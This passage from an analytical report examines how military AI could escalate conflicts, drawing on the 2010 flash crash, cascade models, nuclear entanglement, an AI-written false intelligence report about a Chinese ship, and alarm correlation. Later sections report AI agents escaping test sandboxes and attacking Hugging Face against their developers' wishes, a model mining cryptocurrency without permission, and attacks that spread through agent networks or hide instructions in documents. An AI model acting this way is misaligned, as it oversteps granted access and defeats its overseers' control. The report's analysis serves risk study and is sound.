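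A 9 percent response is weak. For this loop to run away on its own, each contract the program sold would have had to set off more than 11 contracts of further trading. But other loops were running at the same time. Falling prices triggered standing orders to sell, and some traders sell whenever they see a price falling. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser, said in a speech that October, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, that many firms also stopped trading because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real.

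By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Trading then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

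The pause seems to have helped, given its timing, although the low price may have attracted buyers anyway. The fund's program did not change its behaviour and sold roughly half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering, so the price must have recovered because enough buyers had returned. At Amazon, by contrast, someone reset the price but the upward pressure remained.

Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-mini had begun to recover. They trade on several exchanges, and firms had their own automatic pauses, which started at different times. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so people cannot see the field. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40. According to CNNMoney (2010), the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and the market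 briefly lost $1 trillion in value. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

The regulators' evidence does not support the claim, often made, that high-frequency trading was to blame for the crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, for instance, calls these programs the crash's primary drivers. Berman said that high-frequency traders did not directly cause the wave of selling, although they sold along with everyone else as prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' usual pattern of buying and selling did not change during the crash. The crash is therefore a real example of why testing each system alone is not enough.

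### How far the market comparison holds

War lacks the controls that kept the flash crash short. The Chicago exchange could stop all trading in the E-mini because every trade went through it, but, as Scharre noted, nobody has the authority to order a pause in war. War is more like the market in individual shares, where everyone followed their own rules and prices kept collapsing. Regulators responded by testing a common pause for any share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the automatic halt that the Chicago exchange still has for prices that move too far too fast. Warring states would have to agree on a similar pause themselves.

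Markets can also undo much of the damage, as when the exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades of 6 May, but a missile strike can't be reversed. Deaths create new grievances, which raise g and h in Richardson's equations, so both sides keep fighting harder even if their response factors stay the same. Finding out what happened may also take too long. The SEC needed three months to collect and combine its data on share trading, even with the exchanges' help, and enemies would each have only their own records and little reason to share them.

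The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that if a crash can happen in a tightly regulated market, a war could escalate even faster. But other differences between markets and wars make military escalation slower or easier to stop.

Missile exchanges differ from trading spirals partly because each missile can be fired only once, while traders can pass the same contract back and forth all day. If two sides each have 2,000 missiles, begin with salvos of ten and answer every salvo with one that is 10 percent larger, both run out after about 32 rounds. That would take just over five minutes at ten seconds a round, but more than five hours if each missile needs ten minutes to arrive. Distance would therefore give governments time to intervene, although the fighting could do terrible damage if they did not.

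Holding back also has a different effect in war. Frightened traders who withdrew from the market took away the buyers who could have stopped the fall, but a commander who holds fire when unsure whether a warning is real gives the other side less to react to. Militaries can build this restraint into their software by requiring it to wait when the data look strange, or by capping the size of any automatic response. Beckmann and colleagues show that when the model caps each side's reaction, hostility always has a level at which it can settle, however sensitive the two sides are.

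However, restraint can endanger whoever shows it. A navy that waits may lose its ships, whereas a trader who stops trading loses some profit at worst. Commanders who fear a first strike will want a high cap and a short wait, and they cannot easily check what limits the other side has set. A cap can also be so high that the fighting becomes a major war before it settles.

The comparison with markets fits computer networks best, because attacks there need little ammunition and distance hardly slows them. But defenders can use software that only blocks intruders and repairs the damage, an option that traders in a falling market did not have. Such software has a response factor close to zero because it sends nothing back for the attacker's systems to react to.

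## How a local incident spreads to other systems and countries

An incident spreads horizontally when it sets off reactions in systems or countries that had no part in it, whereas two rivals can escalate against each other without involving anyone else. How far an incident spreads depends on how many other systems or countries it can reach and how readily each reacts.

### How small failures combine

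Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In an encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow traces the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a new safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one alone, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

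Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system. Tight coupling means that the system lacks slack, and complexity means that its parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a system with both properties, a failure can spread before anyone understands it. Military AI systems that act immediately on each other's outputs would have both.

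The theory also explains why catastrophes are rare. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people in 1984, the US government counted 17 American releases over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None of them was that deadly, because some other condition was missing, such as people living nearby. Similarly, most incidents among linked military systems would probably end without a war, but a long peaceful record would not prove that the network was safe.

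Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make networks faster, more densely connected and, because software is easy to copy, larger. In one experiment they describe, a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million AI agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, reaching a million agents takes 20 steps and reaching two million takes 21.

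### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose an incident reaches *n* other systems, and each reacts with probability *p* in a way that creates a new incident. On average, one incident then causes R = n·p more. Those cause R² more, then R³, and so on. Counting the first incident, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to work out whether a disease will spread, and Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, applies it to faults in software written by AI agents.

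The table starts with *p* = 0.1, then adds a person who stops half of the reactions, which lowers *p* to 0.05. The values are illustrative because nobody has measured *n* or *p* for military AI.

| Systems reached (n) | R without a check | Expected incidents | R with a check | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 1.2 | No limit | 0.6 | 2.5 |

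Without a check, going from six links to nine quadruples the expected total, and with twelve links the total has no limit. Small changes in *p* matter just as much near the threshold of R = 1. If a crisis puts forces on alert and *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.12, nine links are enough to push R above 1.

A human check works by lowering *p*. To bring R below 1, people must stop more than 1 − 1/R of the reactions, which is one in six when R is 1.2 and two in three when R is 3. But a formal check may stop few of them. Perrow describes how two American fighter pilots shot down two friendly helicopters in clear weather, after calling them by radio and flying past to look at them. An AI reviewer may not help either. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an outdated notice in teams of AI agents built with six common software frameworks. The notice reached every agent in five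 of the six, even where one agent had the job of reviewing the others' work.

The expected total can also be misleading, because a few large cascades account for most of it. With nine links and p = 0.1, a cascade averages ten incidents, but 39 percent of first incidents cause no reaction. Even with twelve links, where R is 1.2, about two cascades in three would die out. A run of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that R is safely below 1.

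For simplicity, the model gives every system the same number of links, treats all incidents as equally serious and assumes that each link leads to a system the incident has not yet reached. Real networks are finite, so growth must eventually stop. The model also treats each system's reaction as independent of the others, although systems built on the same AI model may all misread the same event.

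When a few systems have far more links than the rest, the danger of a fault spreading can be much greater than the average number of links suggests. Russo examined 33,105 changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. On average, a change shared files with 2.6 others that were open at the same time. But a fault that followed one of these connections would reach a change with about 108 further connections. This is because connections tend to lead to the most connected changes, just as most people's friends have more friends than they do. In a military network, the most connected point might be a headquarters or a data platform that many units share.

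### From cyber operations to physical infrastructure

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an initial failure, its spread and the failure of a safeguard each need separate evidence. There is good evidence of spread in cyber operations. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Russian cyber-attack disabled modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. It also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member. The turbines kept running, and the political safeguard held, as NATO did not treat the attack as an act of war.

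AI agents can also spread an incident through connections that nobody planned. Russo recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in a separate environment, used a shared software store to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. A diagram of the approved connections would have shown no links between the agents, so an estimate of *n* based on it would have been zero.

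Automated retaliation could spread such an incident to a third country. Suppose country A attacks country B through a hijacked server at a power company in country C. B's software traces the attack to the server and disables the server. If the server helps to run the grid, C may lose power even though it had no quarrel with B. C's government would then have to work out whether B meant to cause the outage.

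It is hard to predict how much of a grid will fail. Hammond and colleagues note that the power lines most likely to trigger a collapse may not be the largest or the most heavily loaded. A planner who chose a minor target to limit the damage could therefore still black out a region. Hammond and colleagues also cite research showing that coordinated misinformation about energy use could cause blackouts, so an attacker might not need to enter the grid's computers. However, no automated cyber exchange between states is known to have spread to infrastructure and then caused a war.

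### From conventional fighting to nuclear forces

Some satellites, sensors and communications networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which strategists call entanglement. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten these shared systems, even those in space or far from the fighting. The United States added to the problem in the last decade of the Cold War, when it began giving conventional roles to command systems that had served only nuclear operations, according to The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*.

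Fighting could spread through attacks on American early-warning satellites, which watch for nuclear missiles but can also detect conventional ones and help defences shoot them down. In a war in the Pacific, Chinese commanders might disable one so that their conventional missiles could get through. Washington would then lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack and could not be sure why China had done it. It might put nuclear forces on alert, which China could read as preparation for a first strike. The two governments may also disagree about what such an attack means. According to The National Interest, China regards attacks on American satellites as part of conventional war, a view the Trump administration rejected.

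AI targeting could make this kind of inadvertent escalation more likely. Software that ranks targets by military value would rate a satellite's ground station highly because so many forces depend on it. The commander who approves the strike may not know that the station is part of a nuclear system unless someone has labelled it. Planners can add these labels and governments can agree to leave certain systems alone, but states keep many details of their nuclear command systems secret.

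There is a serious case that entanglement is less dangerous than it looks. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that countries have used and attacked weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war. It adds that combining the two roles may even deter attacks, because an attacker cannot be sure what it would hit. The war in Ukraine also supports this view. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

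Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. After an American attack on the same radar, Russia would find that fear much harder to dismiss. Deterrence through entanglement also requires the attacker to know that a target has a nuclear role. It would fail if software recommended the target and nobody recognised that role.

### From local wars to great powers

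An incident can also spread through defence commitments between governments. China has put pressure on Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and the United States has a treaty to defend the Philippines. If an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat sank a Philippine ship there by mistake, the US government would have to decide whether to honour that treaty, even though nobody in Beijing had ordered the attack.

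Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine how smaller wars could lead to one between great powers. Their paper, from August, multiplies four factors:

- how often smaller wars occur
- how often great powers join on opposite sides
- how often this creates pressure to escalate
- how often attempts to calm the crisis fail

The overall risk is the product of these factors, so modest changes in several of them compound. If AI raised each of the last three by 20 percent, the risk would rise by 73 percent.

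The Cold War included dozens of proxy wars, in which the superpowers backed opposing sides, and none led to a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues argue that this was because crisis management kept a high risk under control, not because the risk was low. The superpowers had channels for talking, hours in which to decide and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. They also controlled their proxies only loosely, which created "natural firebreaks". A patron could say that it had not ordered an attack, and its rival could choose to accept this. In Korea, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft, and American officials who knew about it kept quiet.

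Some of the evidence for this explanation is weak. Kempkey and colleagues cite 1,152 false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but these are a poor measure of how close proxy wars came to spreading. They also cite a more relevant study of 58 attempts by great powers to protect allies. In 41 percent of those cases, the promise of protection failed to stop the opponent from escalating.

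The risk of escalation could have been considerable even though no proxy war led to a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. If there had been 36 proxy wars, each with a 5 percent chance of leading to a superpower war, there would still have been about a one in six chance that none did. This record also covers only wars between those two countries. China's entry into the Korean War shows that a local war could spread to another major power.

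Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI could weaken the barriers that keep proxy wars from spreading to the great powers backing them. An autonomous weapon in a proxy's hands might mistake a great power's forces for its intended target. Shared surveillance and intelligence would draw patrons further into the fighting, while AI-generated disinformation would make it harder for governments to trust what they hear in a crisis. A patron whose software supplied the coordinates for a strike would also find it harder to deny involvement.

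The paper also gives counterarguments. States often use proxies to avoid fighting each other directly. Russia did so in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the confrontation with NATO grew much worse only when Russia invaded openly in 2022. AI may make a patron's help easier to hide, and it could improve early warning and crisis communication. Hammond and colleagues likewise suggest that reliable AI might avoid some of the misjudgements that worsen human conflicts.

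Kempkey and colleagues conclude that this route is "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war, though the increase may be small. The effect depends largely on whether AI makes a patron's role easier to hide or to prove, and it could do either. A cheap drone built from common parts is easy to disown, but a live feed of targeting data may leave a record that the other side can steal.

### When links contain an incident

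Cutting every link would also remove ways to stop an incident. For example, a second radar might show that a supposed missile is a flock of birds, but only if the operator can see its data. In the cascade model, a new link raises *n* but may lower *p*. If a network grows from nine links per system to twelve, it becomes safer only if *p* falls from 0.1 to below 0.075. The new links could lower *p* that much if they bring independent information, but they would increase the risk if they only repeat the same alarm.

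Central control can contain an incident that starts at the edge of a network. Xie and colleagues tested teams in which every AI agent reported to one supervisor. An error planted in a subordinate reached only 10 to 16 percent of the agents, but an error planted in the supervisor reached all of them. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found a similar pattern in simulations of 10,000 agents that had agreed on one of two words. They then added agents that always used the other word. In the network with the most unevenly distributed connections, these holdouts could typically overturn the agreement with 3 percent of the population if they held the best-connected positions. The holdouts needed 16 percent if placed at random and 35 percent if placed at the edges.

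Choosing a word is very different from deciding whether to fire, so these percentages do not apply to a military network. But both experiments suggest that the best-connected system needs the strongest checks, since it can stop an error or pass it to all the others. An enemy would also have the most reason to corrupt that system.

Perrow also argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only those at the top can see the whole system, but that complex systems need local control, because the people closest to an unexpected failure are best able to understand it. He found no clear way to have both without redesigning the system. Later research on AI agents suggests a compromise. Studies cited in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) found that teams with a hierarchy coped better with faulty agents than teams of equals, and that a moderate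 number of links between agents worked better than very many or very few.

Within an alliance, a patron that supplies targeting data can withhold coordinates near another great power's forces. Rivals have no common headquarters, so they may have to rely on physical distance between their systems instead. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in narrow, separate lanes. Rival navies could likewise keep their uncrewed vessels far enough apart that a sudden turn by one vessel would not trigger a reaction from the other side's software.

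## How false information passes through linked systems

In the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report written with the help of AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. The incident is the clearest public case of an AI error moving through a military organisation and almost causing an armed operation against another great power.

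### The Chinese ship

The error began when a special operations analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

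Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's story as placing this check "only just before the planned operation". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but this looks like a misreading, since CNN reported that the analyst wrote the report and officials found the error.

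The military called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was.

The military did not confirm the story. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. The news agency AFP also got no immediate reply from Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). A Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the military assesses "hundreds of potential threats" each day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports (Ornedo, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026).

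The public account therefore rests on anonymous sources. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for independent investigations of this incident and any similar failures the Pentagon has kept quiet, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). An investigation could establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

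### How a guess gained authority

Nobody added evidence as the claim moved up the chain of command, but each new reader had more reason to believe it. The analyst knew that the claim came from a chatbot. The next readers saw a document in the usual format, which Schuler notes apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. Once aircraft were in the air, the preparations may have made the claim seem well established.

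If the report had labeled the cargo claim as a chatbot's unchecked inference, a commander could have asked someone to read the manifest before sending aircraft. But different parts of the US military use different AI tools and safety procedures, and CNN's sources said there was no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

The danger in this incident came from bad information inside one side's forces, and it developed slowly enough for people to catch the mistake. People accepted the chatbot's answer, circulated the report, prepared the boarding and then stopped it. The incident was not a flash war, because people took part throughout and no Chinese AI system was reacting to an American one.

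The claim that the report "almost started a war" is also one source's judgement. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that another Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. The affair angered China but did not lead to fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, because the Chinese crew or government might have resisted before anyone could inspect the cargo.

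Old information can do as much damage as invented information. The senators' letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in the American strike in Minab. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and others who blamed people for the attack, which killed more than 150. Both accounts may be true, since people are responsible for keeping a target database up to date and software passes on whatever the database contains.

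Missing information can mislead too. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea. A data link that shares the positions of friendly forces had failed for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *five minutes of chaos how the navy shot down its own jet* (2025). People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and two returning jets were labelled "unknown". An automated system could make the same mistake if it treated a missing "friendly" label as a sign of an enemy, though nothing in that account points to AI.

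### When a second warning adds nothing

The usual protection against a false report is to ask for a second source. This works only if the second source does not share the first one's errors.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. Suppose also that the chance of an attack at any given check is 1 in 100,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

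P(attack, given an alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the chance of an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. It is easier to see with whole numbers. In 100 million checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only 990 of roughly 101,000 alarms would be real, so a single alarm means about a 1 percent chance of attack.

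If a second system is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, both systems would detect the same 980 of the 1,000 attacks, and both would raise a false alarm during the same check only about 100 times. When both raise an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore 980 in 1,080, or about 91 percent.

If the two systems always err together, the second alarm adds no information, and the chance of a real attack stays at about 1 percent. An officer who assumed that the systems erred independently would put that chance at 91 percent.

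Most real pairs of systems probably fall in between. The table shows what happens as the second system repeats more of the first one's false alarms.

| Share of false alarms repeated | Real double alarms | False double alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 10% | 980 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 100% (always err together) | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |

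If a linked system repeats just one in 100 of another system's false alarms, the chance that an alarm from both is real falls from near certainty to about 50%. Nobody has published the rate at which military AI systems repeat false alarms, so a commander has no good way of knowing which row of the table applies.

Systems that run the same AI model or receive the same faulty data are probably closer to the bottom row. In the ship incident, a second analyst who asked the same chatbot the same question might well have received the same wrong answer. Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee independence either, because companies train their models on much of the same public text.

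Intelligence agencies mistook repetition for confirmation even before they used language models. A single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, was the source of almost 100 American intelligence reports about mobile biological-weapons laboratories. The laboratories did not exist, but the claim became part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. AI makes this mistake easier to make, because one model can summarise a weak report in many documents, and another can later count those documents as separate evidence.

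A crisis also makes every alarm more convincing. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same system means a 50 percent chance of an attack instead of 1 percent. Officials are right to take the alarm more seriously if the danger really has risen. But if they fear an attack because of an earlier false report, that error makes the next one more believable.

### Petrov's judgement in 1983

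Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had to judge an alarm of this kind on 26 September 1983. He was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov could not launch missiles, but Soviet leaders would rely on the centre's assessment. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

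Petrov doubted the warning partly because the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. He also expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. In the calculation, the five reports count as closer to one alarm than to five because they came from the same system. The small number of missiles was evidence against an attack. If only one real attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms always looked this small, the chance of an attack would fall from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000.

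Soviet ground radar could provide a more independent check, but it could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. In the example above, if one system raises an alarm and an independent system that should be able to detect an attack reports nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 1 in 10,000. Waiting for that second reading is valuable, though it leaves less time to decide.

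Engineers could build Petrov's reasoning into software as a fixed rule, but if the rule dismissed every attack of five missiles or fewer, an enemy who learned it could begin with five. Petrov was uncertain, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. His case shows that a person can stop a false warning by using knowledge that the warning system lacks, but not how often other officers would do the same.

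### Telling an order from a malfunction

Even accurate information about an attack may not show whether anyone intended it. Suppose an AI agent operated by country A's military breaks into a computer network in country B and disables it. Even after B traces the agent to A, there are at least four possible explanations for the attack.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
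|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The agent misread its task or surroundings | A's engineers can reproduce the fault |
| Excess of instructions | The agent used forbidden means to reach an approved goal | Records of its task and limits |
| Hijacking | An outsider took control of the agent or fed it false instructions | Traces of a break-in on A's systems |
| Order | An official told the agent to attack | The order, or further attacks with the same aim |

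All four could leave the same traces on B's network. Most of the evidence needed to distinguish them is in A's records, which B cannot see.

The right response depends on why A's agent attacked. Retaliation would not repair a faulty agent, and it would reward a hijacker who wanted A and B to fight. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the actions of its organs even when they exceed their instructions. By the same logic, A would probably be responsible for its military's agent. B could then claim compensation, but it still would not know whether to expect another attack.

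AI agents have already entered outside networks without any government's order. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had done so during tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to hunt for software vulnerabilities inside a closed test, a case ABC News covered that July in *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research tests AI models, as saying that the models understood OpenAI did not want them to break out and hack another company, "but they did it anyway". If so, the case looks more like models exceeding their instructions than a simple malfunction.

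OpenAI had its own records and a strong interest in finding out what went wrong, but it took five weeks from the first news reports to publish its fuller findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A government that had lost a military network would probably want an answer within hours. In September, OpenAI paused training for a second time because its agents had escaped again, despite security upgrades made after the first incident (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). A government could therefore sincerely promise its rival that it had fixed a dangerous agent and be wrong.

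Agents from private companies make attribution even harder. In March 2026 developers affiliated with China's Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and tried to mine cryptocurrency. If such a server belonged to another country's armed forces, its operators might mistake the connection for Chinese espionage.

A also has a credibility problem, because a government that ordered the attack could blame a malfunction too. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A ordered it. If an innocent government would always claim a malfunction and a guilty one would do so 90 percent of the time, hearing the claim lowers B's estimate only to 47 percent. Convincing records would lower it from 50 percent to 9 percent if an innocent government would always share them and a guilty one could fake them only 10 percent of the time.

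A hotline could carry those records quickly, but A may not want to send them because they could expose how its agents work and which other networks the agents have entered. Even if A is innocent, it might therefore refuse to share its best evidence, and B could mistake its secrecy for guilt.

### Deliberate deception

Errors like these can also be caused deliberately. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. In June 2021, public tracking data showed two NATO warships sailing from the Ukrainian port of Odesa almost to the entrance of Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Someone had faked the tracks, and a live webcam showed the ships still at the quay in Odesa. An automated coastal defence that relied on the tracking data alone would have registered two hostile warships approaching.

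Fabricated media can reach leaders directly. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read a fake news story in which an Israeli official threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered that the story was false, and the matter ended there. Generative AI would now let a forger add a matching video, a recorded phone call and reports from several apparently unrelated sites. Each item would seem to confirm the others, even though one person had made them all.

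Military AI can be easy to fool in ways that would not fool a person. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a detection system trained to recognise walking people. Some somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. For crisis management, the greater danger is the opposite error, in which a false signal causes a system to report an attack that is not happening.

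The ship incident suggests how an enemy could feed false information to a chatbot. Because the chatbot drew on public information as well as secret intercepts, a forger could have misled it by posting a false cargo record online. Once the chatbot had mixed the forgery with intelligence, readers of a classified report would have had little reason to suspect that the claim came from a public website. A forger can also hide instructions in a document that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. The forger could work for a third country or an armed group that would benefit from a war between the other two countries.

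Deception meant to protect forces can also escalate a conflict. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped someone linked to Iran from using its Claude models to gather public information on American naval positions. A navy might respond to such tracking by broadcasting false positions. But if the invented ships appeared to be heading for an enemy's coast, the enemy's software could treat them as preparation for an attack.

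### How AI could improve verification

The same technology can help people catch false information before they act on it. The simplest improvement would be for software to show its evidence. If an analyst's tool linked every claim to the line of the document that supported it, the officer approving an operation could open the manifest and check the cargo entry in a few minutes. The tool could also keep a warning in every later version of a report, even after reformatting.

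AI can also compare far more sources than a person could read during a crisis. It could test a suspicious ship track by looking for impossible speeds, checking satellite pictures and searching footage from nearby port cameras. Neutral governments could use similar tools on public data to judge rival claims about whether a fleet was moving.

Better detection would reduce false alarms, but independent evidence can help more. In the earlier example, cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise the chance that a single alarm was real from 1 percent to 9 percent. Adding an independent system as good as the original raised it to 91 percent when both sounded the alarm. However, a military that acts only when both systems agree would miss 20 of every 1,000 attacks instead of 10. Those extra misses may be well worth accepting when the decision is whether to launch nuclear weapons, but perhaps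 not when a ship is defending itself against a missile.

An AI checker has to be independent of the system that wrote the report. A chatbot asked to review its own cargo report could confidently repeat any mistake in it. It would be better to give a different model the original manifest without the first model's conclusion. The two models could still share a flaw, so a person or a different kind of sensor should confirm claims that could lead to an attack.

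Digital signatures can show that a photograph or video has not changed since a particular camera or organisation signed it. They would help a government prove that a statement came from its leader. But a signed photograph of a staged scene would still mislead people, and many genuine recordings from a war zone will have no signature. For a ship's cargo, the strongest evidence comes from opening the containers, as the inspectors did with the *Yinhe*.

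## How much time is left for human decisions

Checking a warning takes time, and people can stop an escalation only if they act before someone does irreversible harm. That gives a simple test. Intervention works only if

time until an irreversible act > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to reach the other side

A government that only has to hold back its own forces can skip the last step. The time each step takes adds up, so speeding up one does little if another takes much longer. For example, a hotline that connects two leaders in seconds cannot make up for the two weeks a government needs to notice an intruder.

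### Four crises compared

| Crisis | Time before the damage | Time people need | Can they intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clash between drones | A fraction of a second, in an imagined case | Several seconds to identify one aircraft | No |
| Cyber intrusion | 27 seconds to 29 minutes for the intruder to spread | A median of 14 days to notice | Rarely before it spreads |
| Missile warning | 10 to 30 minutes | Minutes to check and decide, plus any time to reach the other side | Sometimes |
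| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 5 or 6 days to decide, hours to send a message | Yes |

Thirteen days is about a million times as long as one second, so no single answer covers all four cases.

Nobody has published timings from a real clash between automated drone forces. The figure in the table comes from Altmann and Sauer's hypothetical encounter between two swarms. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. A supervisor who needed that long would not finish assessing the first drone before the hypothetical exchange ended.

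The cyber figures are measurements, but they come from criminal attacks on companies and other organisations, not from conflict between states. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they entered. The fastest took 27 seconds. Often one group breaks in and passes its access to another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases.

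Those intruders were mostly hiding, whereas a government would notice almost at once if an attack switched off a military network. It could still need weeks to learn who was responsible, and the evidence may be gone by then. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in networks whose owners typically kept records for only 90 days. People will often be too late to prevent the first damage in a cyber exchange, but they can still decide whether to retaliate if their software has not already done so.

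A missile warning leaves a little more time. Suppose officers need eight minutes to check an alarm and five more to brief the head of government. A missile with a 30-minute flight would leave 17 minutes for the decision, while one with a 10-minute flight would land before the briefing ended. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the time to decide depends on the distance between two rivals.

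### Thirteen days in 1962

In October 1962 President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet nuclear missile bases in Cuba. The crisis that followed lasted 13 days, as Coleman recounts in *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. The two sides reached a settlement in that time without knowing how long they had.

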